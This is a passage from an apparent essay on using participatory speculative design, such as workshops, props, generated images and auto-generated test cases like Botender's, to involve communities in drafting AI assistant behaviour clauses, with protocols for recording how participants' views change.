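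The sharpest disagreement came in the third week. Seven Black women designed a utopia called "Count Your Blessings 1 by 1", in which a device like a fitness tracker would gauge people's emotions, record acts of kindness and identify neighbours who needed help. Two white participants objected. Morgan, whom strangers often tried to "rescue" with religious messages, did not want anyone else deciding what kind of love they needed. Sophia, who worked with queer young people, asked how the device would measure love and whether it would seek consent before sending help. Shauna, another participant, replied that in her community people did things for one another before anyone had to ask. Staff from Detroit Action explained each side to the other. Afterwards, a member of the utopia group said that none of it should happen unless the community wanted it. Morgan accepted the idea of community care as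 long as it was based on relationships rather than surveillance.

This exchange would be useful to someone drafting a clause on whether an assistant may offer unrequested help. It contains two considered positions, the experience behind each, and a condition, local control, that made them easier to reconcile, none of which a vote on the device would have recorded.

In the fourth week, the organisers randomly divided the participants into two groups and asked each to invent an alternative economy. Both groups chose shared childcare without consulting each other. Lu and colleagues credit the weeks of discussion and the fact that most participants were caregivers. But the organisers had also shown videos that week about alternative economies, including care economies, which may have suggested the idea to both groups. The agreement on childcare also did not resolve the earlier argument about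 monitoring, which was a different subject.

Lu and colleagues argue that a community has no shared vision until people meet and create one. If they are right, an organiser can report what these participants came to want over five weeks with these materials, but not "what Detroiters want". Detroit Action still used the childcare vision to set priorities, and participants helped it canvass before the city election that autumn.

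### What the result will count for

Participants should know before they start what will happen to their conclusions. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the outcome. The last column applies each rung to a behaviour specification.

| Rung | What citizens can do | Example for a clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Sit on a committee that exists to win their support | A company publicises a workshop on a clause it has already adopted |
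| 2. Therapy | Receive treatment for attitudes that officials see as the problem | Tenants who distrust the assistant attend a class on trusting it |
| 3. Informing | Hear about a decision, with no means of changing it | The company publishes the clause |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Residents comment on a draft |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide | A residents' panel recommends wording |
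| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with those in power | Staff and residents must agree on the wording |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats | Residents outvote staff on the drafting committee |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A tenants' union writes the clause and hires the developer |

Arnstein calls the first two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. OpenAI's process, in which the public can only comment, is on the fourth rung.

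A small group should not control a clause that governs everyone, although the ladder seems to imply that higher is always better. Twenty-four people from one organisation could fairly negotiate the rules for an assistant that serves their own housing estate. If they had the same power over a model with hundreds of millions of users, almost everyone affected would have no say. For a general-purpose model, it is more defensible to give the group the right to put a concern on the agenda and receive a written answer by a fixed date. The company can keep a right of refusal if it states the permitted grounds beforehand, such as a conflict with the law or with a hard rule. Participants also need the right to reject the question and to stop the company from presenting the final clause as theirs.

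A year-long project in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, shows what can happen when nobody has settled these matters. In *Exploring the use of speculative design as a participatory approach*, Tsekleves, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether speculative design could bring older people into policymaking. Their four workshops in 2019 drew 78 civil servants and leaders of community groups, nearly all college or university educated. Twenty older residents also joined two of the workshops. The researchers trained 18 of the officials and community leaders as "champions" to take the method back to their workplaces.

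The method was unfamiliar, and many champions treated it as a way to solve current problems. Their average self-rated knowledge rose from 6.9 to 8.2 out of 10, yet when the researchers asked them to explain speculative design to a child, they mostly repeated words from the training. Younger or junior participants tended to defer to people of higher rank. Tsekleves and colleagues attribute much of this to Malaysian hierarchy and schooling, but they had no comparison group from another country. They also offer the simpler explanation that the civil service champions were middle managers with day-to-day problems to deal with.

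The project's main artefact was an imagined bus service that gave older passengers priority seats and used flashing lights to eject rule-breakers from them. Of the 85 people who responded at public showings, most of them older residents, 53 thought such a service necessary and two did not. Many doubted that it would work or worried about the price of the card, 350 ringgit (about £65). Officials at a national meeting on ageing also received the prototypes warmly. This led to no policy, and the researchers say it is unclear how the ideas would get into one. Champions had already warned that they needed approval from senior managers, and one said that such exercises are sometimes "for show". Several months later, a ministry asked for help with a workshop, but it wanted solutions for nursing homes.

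### Whose fears, and whose decision

*Republic of Salivation* prompted the best-known dispute over whether speculative designers present privileged people's fears as everyone's future. In the project, the designers Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta imagined a state that responds to famine by rationing food according to each citizen's job. The Museum of Modern Art in New York featured it in an online series on design and violence. The design researchers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira objected that hunger of this kind is already ordinary for many people outside the rich world, and that only a comfortable audience could take it for a dystopia. Choosing a dystopia means assuming whose values matter. That is a problem for anyone trying to learn what a community values, even if the project could be defended as a way to unsettle museum visitors, who are mostly comfortable.

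At the Detroit workshops, the researchers illustrated a dystopian future with a clip from *Black Mirror* in which people have implants that record all their memories. Most participants were alarmed, but Kisha, a retired computer technician in her 80s, said she would like an implant because at her age she could hardly remember one day to the next. Derrick, a college student, realised he had been designing without people like her in mind. Lu and colleagues concluded that their own education and relative youth had shaped their idea of a dystopia. The clip reflected the researchers' fears, as the critics would expect, and they found this out only because someone with different fears was there and felt able to disagree.

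The other main criticism is that consultation can serve as cover for a decision already made. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". It distinguishes participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation, which is short and occasional, and participation as justice, which requires a lasting, mutually beneficial partnership. Its example is city planning, where officials may require a workshop before they grant a permit, and experts hold one and ignore what people say. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement.

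Kallina and colleagues compared their survey and interviews of practitioners at AI companies with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving people, whereas 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. Companies mostly involved outsiders late, to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees had seen users or other affected people help decide what a system was for. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

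The sample was mostly male and British, and the researchers recruited most of it through a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for the companies that write specifications for the largest models. Kallina and colleagues think that people interested in participation were more likely to respond; if so, ordinary practice may be worse. Late involvement matters particularly for speculative artefacts, because people who see a finished prototype can comment on the reply but had no say in choosing the question.

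One remedy is to let the community lead the speculation. *Negotiating sustainable futures in communities through participatory speculative design* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with food growers in a poor English neighbourhood where researchers had been active since 2015. The workshops were developed after the director of a local business asked for help imagining the community's future. Such a project is less likely to start from an outsider's dystopia, and Kisha's intervention shows that participants can correct one. But nobody has compared community-led and designer-led sessions on the same question, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

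Payment is easier to justify as fair than as a way to improve the data. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise participation as work by asking for consent and offering compensation. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. In Ocean View, participants received 200 rand in phone credit and 300 rand (about $18) for attending all the workshops, which took three full days. Half of them still dropped out. A larger sum or childcare might have kept more of them, but the project did not test this.

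The evidence for long partnerships is somewhat better. Detroit Action's staff knew the participants well enough to calm the argument over the tracker, and the organisation was still there to use the results. The research group in Ocean View had worked in the township for eight years. But this kind of trust takes time to build, and Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale easily. A company with users in a hundred countries could form such partnerships in only a few places, and would have to justify which places it chose.

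Binding commitments most directly address the charge that participation serves as cover, since a company that must answer a recommendation cannot quietly drop it. The evidence for them is indirect. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 28% of practitioners cited legal requirements as a reason to involve people, but those who did ranked them second in importance. This suggests that companies take participation more seriously when it is required. In Detroit, Ocean View and Kuala Lumpur, no company or government had promised beforehand to act on the result, so these projects cannot show what people would say if they knew it would be binding. The mothers' request for playgrounds suggests that people might then ask for more.

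## Choosing and making the artefact

Every form of artefact leaves something out, and people cannot object to what they cannot see, so the chosen form has to show the behaviour that the clause being tested governs. One way to check this is to imagine how the artefact would look under the opposite clause. Suppose a clause allows an assistant to contact a tenant's family in an emergency. If the artefact would look the same under a clause that forbade this, reactions to it are not evidence for either clause.

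### The main forms

| Form | What people can judge | What it hides | Cost | Closeness to a chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | Appearance, layout, atmosphere | Wording, sound, timing, purpose, upkeep | Seconds per image, plus staff to write prompts | Low |
| Physical prop | Size, position, who can reach it | What the system would say, and how it would fail | Cheap materials, long sessions | Low |
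| Storyboard or acted scene | A sequence of events and its effect on people | Anything its writer did not think of | Hours of writing, more with actors | Moderate |
| Written case | One request and one reply, word for word | Long conversations, gradual effects | Minutes per case | High |
| Live model following a draft rule | Replies to requests that participants think up | Rare failures, effects across many users | Engineering time and supervision | Highest |

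Generated images are quick to make, but they steer discussion towards whatever they can show. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops held at a Japanese science museum in September 2025 with 31 people, from schoolchildren to the over-60s. Eight groups imagined future cities with digital signs. Over two to four rounds, a facilitator turned each group's discussion into a prompt, showed the group the new picture and asked for comments.

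Several people in one group wanted signs that would help after a disaster, for example by announcing in a park that supplies had arrived. The facilitator put these ideas into the prompt, but they barely appeared in the picture, which mostly showed roads. The group then discussed lanes and traffic, although nobody had rejected the disaster signs. One participant asked where the park was and made no further recorded contribution. In other groups, spoken guidance, multilingual information and the purposes of the signs also faded from the discussion, while the street layouts became more detailed.

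Kubota and colleagues had no group that worked without pictures, so the discussions might have narrowed even without them. The first author, who led the analysis, had also suspected the effect while facilitating. Even so, in the records, the disaster signs are in the prompt but hardly visible in the picture.

The pictures did change some minds. Another group had proposed displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. When members saw all of these pictured together in one street, they called the scene artificial and tiring to look at. One member now preferred to show each person only the information they wanted.

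It would still be hard to derive a clause for a chatbot from that reaction. A chatbot replies to particular requests, and a picture of a city shows neither a request nor a reply. People who dislike a street full of screens may want an assistant that volunteers less information, or they may only want a street with more trees. The organiser would have to guess which and base the clause on that guess. A picture of a pensioner smiling at a tablet has the same problem, because the assistant could be refusing to discuss medicines or recommending doses.

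Images are the right form when the system's job is to make images. In the workshops described in *Generative AI as a Playful yet Offensive Tourist* (2025), citizens uploaded photographs, including some of their own cities, wrote prompts and judged how an image generator changed the photographs, so they were responding directly to the behaviour in question. For other systems, images are less direct and can take a lot of time and staff to produce, because prompting takes skill. *WeDesign* (2025) describes a consultation on public spaces in which each team of two or three citizens had its own AI specialist and an architect or planner, and spent three hours writing and refining prompts. Images can also anchor people on the first version they see and reproduce stereotypes.

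Physical props suit questions about where a device sits and who can use it. The cardboard printer in the UTOPIA project worked well because page make-up involves reaching and moving. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held in 2024 and 2025, the first two with members of the public. Eight people came to the first and six to the second, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories that began with an AI agent having done something extraordinary or awful overnight. They then built agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm its community. The two workshops produced 14 props. Because a Play-Doh agent cannot respond to questions, most of what a specification writer could use is in the maker's story, which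 is lost if the organiser only photographs the props.

Storyboards and acted scenes add a sequence of events. The story cards in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025) feature an imagined agent called Idy, and the researchers asked designers, one at a time, what Idy could do to help a character named Sandra. Participants can also write the fiction themselves. In five workshops that Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) studied, people wrote autobiographies set in the future and built prototypes that belonged in them. The mild conflicts that followed led participants to discuss their differing values. An acted scene adds hesitation, interruption and tone of voice, which matter for an assistant that speaks. But no two performances are identical, and the audience may be reacting to the actor rather than the assistant.

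The main weakness of a storyboard is that its writer controls the characters as well as the assistant. If the last panel shows a grateful daughter, the writer has already told participants what to think of the assistant's call to her. It is safer to end the story after the assistant acts and ask participants what happens next.

A written case shows one request and one reply. For a text assistant, this format is very close to the real behaviour and costs almost nothing to make. Everyone sees the same words, and the organiser can change one sentence and ask again. Written cases don't show gradual effects well, such as a reminder that is welcome once and irritating the tenth time. A reply written by hand may also be one that no model would give.

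A live model removes that last problem, and participants can test it with requests that the organiser would never have thought of. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) instructed language models to be rude and tried them on themselves. One of them described a personal difficulty, and the model asked, in effect, why they were wasting time on it. The researcher put down the phone and got on with other things. GPT-4's ordinary reply, with its sympathy and list of suggestions, kept the researcher engaged for longer without easing the distress. Another time, a model told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. These are anecdotes, but few storyboard writers would have invented either response.

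Live models are also harder to control. The same request can produce different replies, so the facilitator should save each exchange and have the group discuss the saved text. A model given a rule in its prompt may also apply it differently from a model trained on it, so a session with a prompted model is only a rough guide to how a trained one would behave. PolicyPad, a shared editor for drafting such rules, lets each member of a group test the current draft on a model.

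A project can use these forms in sequence. Props and storyboards are more useful while the question is still open, because they let people raise concerns that nobody anticipated. Written cases and live models are better once there is a draft clause to test.

### Realism, plausibility, ambiguity and strength

Within any form, the designer controls four settings, including realism (how finished the artefact looks) and plausibility (how likely it is that such a thing could exist). UTOPIA's cardboard printer was crude but entirely plausible, whereas a polished film about a mind-reading assistant would look finished but be implausible. Realistic detail attracts comments on the detail itself. When Kubota and colleagues showed a street scene to a group made up mainly of schoolchildren, the group criticised the width of the road and pavement. For a behaviour clause, it makes sense to keep the assistant's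 wording realistic and everything else sketchy.

Schneiders and colleagues' third workshop was largely a test of plausibility. Its 43 participants came from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations. They worked in five groups, each with two or three of the props and a workbook based on the earlier workshops. The groups placed the imagined agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, according to when they thought each could be developed and deployed. They also considered whether the agents would work, how to improve them, and what resources government and industry would have to provide.

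This is a sensible way to find out which ideas are impossible, but it does not show which are desirable. For example, an assistant that scans tenants' messages for signs of debt might be feasible next year but still unwelcome. Each workshop also recruited new participants, so the people who had made the props were not there to say whether a suggested improvement kept what they cared about. Schneiders and colleagues now favour involving the same people throughout. They also acknowledge that their introductions to AI, which opened the first two workshops, may have influenced participants.

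An artefact that leaves more open gives people room to raise their own concerns, but a more precise one makes their answers easier to compare. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 cards made to help designers set values against possible harms. The team treats ambiguity as useful and puts conflicting considerations side by side to create "productive friction". But their early cards, which took values directly from ethical frameworks, proved too abstract, so they added concrete prompts and questions about knock-on effects. They tested the toolkit on designers, who are used to vague briefs, and the public may need more help. A good scene for a clause makes clear what the assistant did but leaves open whether it should have done it.

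The fourth setting is the strength of the provocation, or how far the artefact departs from what people find normal or comfortable. Cai and colleagues set it high in a two-hour workshop with 17 people, which was an early attempt to apply speculative design to the manners of AI models. Participants spent five minutes describing how AI systems usually behave, and came up with "apologetic", "customer service" and "kindergarten teacher". They spent five minutes inverting the list and another five considering how the inverted qualities might help people. Then five teams had 45 minutes to design an AI system that was useful because it was antagonistic.

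One team proposed an assistant that rudely interrupts people who are about to overspend on takeaway food. Another proposed a rehearsal partner that would play a hostile relative so that young LGBTQ+ people could practise coming out. The teams had found situations in which people might need something other than politeness, and a poll on whether assistants should be polite would probably have missed these situations.

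One drawback of the inversion exercise was that the most extreme opposites, such as a chatbot modelled on the forum 4chan, seemed to come to mind most easily, while milder ones such as "proactive" came up less often. Specification writers need opinions on the milder ones, because no company is considering a chatbot like that. The participants came from university mailing lists and the researchers' personal networks, and 11 of the 17 had a background in computer science, so another group might have inverted different things.

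Cai and colleagues suggest three limits on antagonistic systems, which also apply to provocative artefacts. People should consent to the experience, the context should suit their state of mind, and a framing such as role-play should make the purpose clear. A tenant who has just received an eviction notice should get a warning before being asked to read a scene about eviction. A facilitator can also present the same scene at two strengths. In the mild version, the assistant asks a tenant whether she can afford the repayment plan she has proposed. In the strong version, it tells her she has already broken three such plans and will break this one. If people accept the first and reject the second, the limit they want lies between them.

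### How Botender generates provocations

A provocation is an artefact or case chosen because it is likely to expose a flaw in a rule or a disagreement among people. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces provocations automatically. The system helps members of a community on Discord, a group-chat platform, design a shared bot. Each rule has a trigger, which sets when the bot should respond, and an action, which sets how. One group in the trial wrote a rule whose trigger was angry or aggressive language and whose action was to behave like an old-time southern cowboy calming his horse.

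Botender searches a draft rule for three kinds of flaw, using a separate chain of language-model steps, or pipeline, for each. The cowboy rule shows what each might find, although the examples here are invented:

- The pipeline for ambiguous wording looks for phrases that people could reasonably interpret in different ways. Members might disagree about whether swearing at a video game counts as "angry", so a case could have someone do that.
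- The pipeline for over-narrow wording infers the rule's broader purpose and looks for situations that the wording leaves out. If the purpose is to calm quarrels, the rule may miss one conducted in icy, polite sarcasm.
- The pipeline for unintended consequences looks for harm to the community, such as discouraging contributions, weakening commitment, enforcing norms unfairly or putting off newcomers. A new member might angrily report harassment and receive a cowboy joke.

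Each pipeline has a detector, a generator and an evaluator. The detector finds a troublesome phrase and explains the problem. The generator writes a message that a member might plausibly post and names the channel it would appear in. Botender gives this message to the bot, which answers under the draft rule. The evaluator reads the message and the answer, and discards the case if the flaw is trivial, if a person could not see the flaw without an explanation, or if the case would require the bot to do something it cannot do. Finally, a selector pools the surviving cases from all three pipelines and picks five, favouring those most likely to make people reconsider the rule and avoiding near-duplicates.

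A model following the rule writes the bot's reply, so participants judge what the rule actually produced. They vote each reply good or bad and can edit the rule. After an edit, Botender reruns the saved cases to show whether a reply people had liked has become worse, and generates new provocations for the new wording. By default, a rule needs three votes before the group can put it into use.

### Whether provocations work better than ordinary cases

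Kuo and colleagues first tested the cases on 90 people recruited online, all with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine rules, a set of five Botender provocations, and a set of five ordinary test cases written by a language model that had been asked for realistic ones. The two sets appeared in random order, and participants did not know which was which. They rated how far they agreed that each case revealed ways to improve the rule, and that people might differ over whether the bot's reply was appropriate.

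| Average rating | Provocations | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals ways to improve the rule | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| People may disagree about the reply | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though Kuo and colleagues call them small for individual cases. The preference was much clearer when participants compared whole sets, and most chose the provocations as the set that revealed more problems. Several said the ordinary cases just showed the bot doing its job.

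The Media Lab study did not show whether any concrete thing to look at would have worked as well as the images. In the Botender study, both sets consisted of concrete cases, so concreteness alone cannot explain the difference. Choosing cases to challenge a rule seems to have an additional effect.

The study does not fully isolate the effect of provocation. The provocations were the best five from a larger pool, chosen after a check on the bot's replies, while the ordinary cases came unselected from a single request. Ordinary cases chosen with equal care might have scored higher. Kuo and colleagues also picked the nine rules so that each flaw Botender is designed to detect appeared in three of them, which favours Botender. It might detect fewer flaws in a carefully drafted clause. Participants also predicted disagreement among other people, and those predictions may not match actual disagreement.

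The biggest limitation is that people only rated the cases, and nobody tested whether the cases led to better rules. To find out, one group would have to revise a rule after seeing provocations and another would have to revise the same rule after seeing ordinary cases. Community members could then judge both versions on cases that neither group had used. Without such a test, we can't rule out that provocations lead people to add exceptions for unusual situations and make the rule worse in common ones.

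Kuo and colleagues then ran a five-day trial with 31 people in six Discord communities, including a research lab, groups of friends and the fans of an indie band. The participants put 69 rules ("tasks" in Botender) into use, made 137 proposals and saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. Of their edits to proposals, 59% responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 6.31 to the statement that the cases helped reveal improvements, and 5.45 to the statement that the cases helped bring out differences of opinion.

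These totals partly reflect the study's design. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to put at least three rules into use. Botender also required people to vote on a case before saving an edit, and saved any generated case they voted on. More importantly, the trial had no comparison group, so we cannot tell what the same communities would have written with ordinary cases or with none.

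The comments are more informative about how cases affect decisions. One group was divided over a rule that mentioned religion, and adopted it after the cases showed the bot handling the subject appropriately. Another group's rule told the bot to "gaslight" people. A member reported that the group hesitated because the replies dismissed people's feelings, but the rule is still in the list of those the group put into use. Seeing a bad reply evidently wasn't enough to make the group drop the rule, perhaps because the five members were close friends and thought it was funny. The band's group disagreed little, and its members said they all thought alike. Botender's bots answer only one message at a time, so neither study covers behaviour that develops over a conversation.

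### When to reject an artefact

Botender's evaluator rejects weak cases before anyone votes on them, and an organiser can do the same for any form of artefact. It helps to show each one to two or three people who will not attend the session and ask them what happened in it. The organiser should rework or drop the artefact if any of these statements is true:

- The artefact would look the same if the clause said the opposite.
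- People cannot tell what the assistant did without an explanation.
- The assistant does something that the real system could not do, and participants' objections depend on it.
- Someone wrote the assistant's reply by hand, and a model following the draft clause does not produce anything like it in several attempts.
- Everyone who sees it gives the same verdict for the same obvious reason.
- Several details could explain a strong reaction, and the organiser has no second version that changes only one of them.
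- The ending, a character's reaction or the styling shows participants which answer the designer prefers.
- The shock comes from something the clause does not govern, such as a death that would have happened whatever the assistant said.
- It could distress someone in the group who has not had a warning and a way to opt out.
- Together with the other artefacts in the session, it shows only the harm of doing too much, or only the harm of doing too little.

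## Running the session and recording how views change

Designers have no standard order for a session with a speculative artefact. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) reviews 32 case studies that used invented scenes or objects to discuss the ethics of a technology. It identifies five stages: exploring the subject, making the scene or object, interacting with it, reflecting on it and analysing the results. None of these stages is for recording what participants expected or believed beforehand. Without that record, an organiser can report what people thought at the end but cannot tell whether their views changed.

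### Why the prediction has to come first

People's memory of an expectation moves towards what they have since seen, so asking them afterwards what they had expected, as the Media Lab study did, is easier than asking beforehand but less accurate. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (Brod, Greve and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 23 schoolchildren on 90 numerical facts, such as how many out of ten animal species are insects. For half the facts, the children guessed before they saw the answer. For the other half, they saw the answer and then said what they would have guessed. The real guesses missed by 2.36 on average and the reconstructed ones by 1.63, about 30% less, although the children had seen the answer only seconds before.

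Much the same is true of beliefs. In the first of two experiments in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), 128 American undergraduates said whether they thought spanking was an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, they read an article that argued for one side, gave their current view and tried to recall their earlier one. Their recollections were biased towards their current views.

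Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that resembles a workshop. High-school students discussed bussing pupils to integrate schools. They met in small groups whose members all agreed with one another, except for one person secretly working for the experimenters, who argued the opposite. The students moved towards that person's view, then remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to those they had first reported. An organiser who ends a session by asking "Did this change your mind?" will therefore miss many changes, and the people who moved furthest may give the least accurate answers.

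People can misremember what they expected even when the outcome surprises them. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they knew them, yet their recalled expectations had shifted towards those outcomes. Training may not help. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people similarly misremembered how confident they had been before a task, and training them to monitor their own thinking made no significant difference. Political division can make recall worse. According to Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from the past?*, the split between vaccinated and unvaccinated people has distorted how people remember the pandemic.

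Making a prediction also changes how people take in the result. In the study by Brod and colleagues, children remembered very unexpected answers well when they had guessed first, but when they had not, they remembered answers less well the more unexpected they were. *Predicting as a learning strategy* describes a related finding that people are more likely to correct a mistake they made confidently than one they were unsure about. This is a reason to record confidence too. All this evidence concerns facts with right answers, so it may not carry over to values. If it does, having participants write down predictions might produce more revisions than the artefact alone.

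### The order of a session

Suppose a housing association is considering the clause "Leave discussion of rent arrears to a housing officer." Participants have heard about the tenant in arrears who writes to the assistant at eleven at night, this time to ask whether she will be evicted, but have not yet seen the assistant's reply. The session then has seven steps, and participants do the first five without talking to each other.

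1. Participants write down what they expect the assistant to say, how far they agree with the clause on a scale from 1 to 7, how sure they are, and why. They write before anyone speaks because people often defer to a confident or senior participant, as junior staff did in Kuala Lumpur.
2. Everyone reads the same saved reply, which a model produced by following the draft clause, so that they all judge the same words.
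3. Participants describe what the assistant did, without saying whether they like it. This shows whether they noticed the same things. Two people who disagree about a reply may simply have read it differently.
4. Anyone who sees a gap between the prediction and the reply names its likely cause: the assistant made a mistake, the clause was unclear, the clause had an effect they had not foreseen, or they want two things that conflict. "No gap" and "don't know" are also acceptable answers. This comes before any revision because a mistake by the model is not in itself a reason to change the clause.
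5. Participants keep or revise their judgement, score the clause again and give a reason. They also describe a case in which they would decide the other way, which shows how far the reason extends.
6. The group discusses the reply, with a list of everyone's concerns on the wall. Discussion brings in experience that some members lack. In Detroit, it produced a condition that brought two opposed sides closer together.
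7. Everyone scores the clause once more in private, because some people go along with a group aloud without agreeing.

Each participant ends up with three scores. The discussion cannot have caused any change between the first and second, because it came later. The artefact may have caused that change, but ten minutes' thought about rent arrears might have had the same effect, and only a comparison group could rule this out. A change between the second and third scores is probably due more to the other participants. Nobody has tested the seven steps as a whole.

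### The record sheet

One sheet can follow a participant through the session. The example below shows how a tenant might complete it.

| What to record | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participant number and scene | On arrival | 7, rent arrears at night |
| Expected reply | Before reading | "Polite. Gives her the office number." |
| Agreement with the clause, certainty and reason | Before reading | 6, fairly sure. "Debt needs a person." |
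| What the assistant did | After reading, before judging | "Said an officer would ring after nine. Didn't say whether she'd be evicted." |
| Gap and likely cause | Before discussion | "Colder than I expected. The rule did that. I hadn't thought about the night." |
| Kept or revised, new score and reason | Before discussion | Revised to 3. "She needs to know tonight that nobody can throw her out tomorrow." |
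| A case that would change the answer | Before discussion | "If she wanted to agree a payment, leave it to the officer." |
| Final score and reason | After discussion | 4. "Someone said it could get the law wrong." |
| A concern the group did not take up | After discussion | "She might not read English well." |

Surveys before and after the session would have recorded only that this tenant's agreement fell from 6 to 4. The sheet shows that she separates telling tenants where they stand from agreeing payments with them, and that she still wants a person to agree payments.

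Participants who keep their view should have to write as much as those who change it. If the sheet had space only for changes, participants would guess that the organiser was hoping for them. The organiser would also lose useful evidence. For example, if a reply surprised 20 of 24 people but only three revised their judgement, the clause may be sturdier than the surprise suggested.

The facilitator keeps a separate record of the list on the wall, noting who raised each concern and what happened to it: accepted, rejected (with the reason), merged with another concern, still in dispute, or not discussed. Every concern starts as "not discussed" and keeps that status until the group addresses it. Only an explicit rejection is evidence that the group decided against a concern.

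### Eight groups at a Japanese science museum

Kubota and colleagues' workshops at Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, show how much a group can lose without such a list. The 31 participants signed up through the museum's website, and 27 said they were interested in science and technology. Each of the two sessions lasted 90 minutes, but demonstrations and a warm-up exercise left only half an hour for imagining future cities.

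Each of the eight groups chose a setting, such as a park or a station, and its members spent about five minutes writing down their ideas. They then saw a picture that the researchers had made in advance, which contained none of those ideas. The rounds of prompts and new pictures started from that picture. Kubota and colleagues used the recordings, worksheets, prompts and pictures to trace what happened to the ideas, and they reported four main findings.

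The pictures left out some of the groups' concerns and added things nobody had asked for. One group's disaster signs hardly appeared. Another group wanted streets with many kinds of vehicle moving at different speeds. One picture showed them, but a later one showed mostly ordinary cars, and the group did not mention the idea in its final presentation. The image models added drones and digital butterflies.

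Participants treated the pictures as provisional, asking for changes, ignoring some of the additions and building on others. When semi-transparent signs appeared in one picture, a participant suggested that such signs could give people information without spoiling the existing city. Another member of that group later wondered how much of the result reflected human tendencies and how much the AI's.

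Groups also developed the look of the city in more detail than its purposes or the infrastructure it would need. One group began with tourist guidance, event information, relief from crowding and trees that played music. After seeing a picture, its members discussed the shape of the displays, how to attach them to trees, and whether they would block the view. They raised practical matters only briefly, such as the shade that large displays would cast and the use of solar power. The picture showed the music as musical notes, but the group said little more about its purpose.

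Some people's contributions became more central than others'. In the group that had asked for disaster information, one person's idea of roads that changed colour to direct traffic took up most space in the picture. That person then led much of the discussion, unlike the participant who had asked about the missing park. But people whose ideas received little attention could still contribute later. The participant who suggested transparent signs to preserve the city's appearance had earlier proposed spoken guidance, which the group had hardly followed up.

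The facilitators, as well as the image models, may have contributed to this pattern. They were researchers who worked on digital signs, and they wrote the prompts and could choose among several pictures.

### Concerns that disappear without a decision

By the end, most of the groups had left out something that their members had raised earlier.

| What the group discussed early on | What its final presentation emphasised | What was missing or barely mentioned |
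|---|---|---|
| Disaster information and colour-changing roads | Road signs and traffic | Disaster information, which only the moderator mentioned |
| Safety warnings in streets and parks | Everyday guidance, safety and scenery | Personalised information and the risk of surveillance |
| Screens on bridges and guardrails | Nature and technology side by side | Showing each person only the information they want |
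| Musical trees and tourist guidance | Harmony with nature and relaxation | Tourist and disaster guidance, and the effects of installing displays |
| Displays on aircraft and ceilings | More places for displays, and robots that give directions | Multilingual information, glare and electricity use |
| Spoken directions and varied vehicles | Small transparent displays, scenery and emergency power | Spoken directions and varied vehicles |

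People drop some topics in any half-hour discussion, and a concern can survive in another form. The first group's interest in timely information, for example, continued in its plans for live traffic guidance. But for most of the missing concerns, there is no record of the groups considering and rejecting them. Some were hard to draw. Others came too late, because facilitators sent a prompt while people were still talking, and anything said after that had to wait for someone to raise it again. In a group of mostly young children, who were producing ideas very quickly, the facilitator joked that the AI was having a hard time and asked them to wait.

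The final picture is poor evidence of what a group values. The group may have rejected a missing concern, forgotten it, merged it with another or been unable to get the model to draw it. Some of what the picture shows may be there only because the model added it.

Seeing only a group's final picture could badly mislead someone writing a specification. The group that had proposed screens on bridges objected to the crowded street, then accepted a final picture with fewer signs and better scenery. Someone who saw only that picture would conclude that these people wanted less information in public places. Their discussion had reached a more useful idea, that people should control what they see, but neither the picture nor the presentation included it. The group concerned with safety warnings gave little space at the end to either personalised information or surveillance. Anyone drafting a clause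 on what an assistant may remember about its users would need to know about both, because more personalised information may mean more surveillance.

The questionnaire could not make up for this. Participants rated how close the pictures were to the future they had imagined, on a scale from −3 to +3. The final pictures averaged 1.87 and the ready-made starting pictures 1.00. Participants gave both ratings at the end, after half an hour of discussing and revising the pictures, so their memory of what they had first imagined had probably changed as well. The starting pictures were also an easy comparison, because they contained none of the participants' ideas.

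Kubota and colleagues could not reliably match the voices on the recordings to the numbered participants, so the records don't show whether the people whose ideas faded were, for instance, older or less used to AI. Numbering the seats and noting who is speaking would avoid this.

### Gaps that people meet in ordinary use

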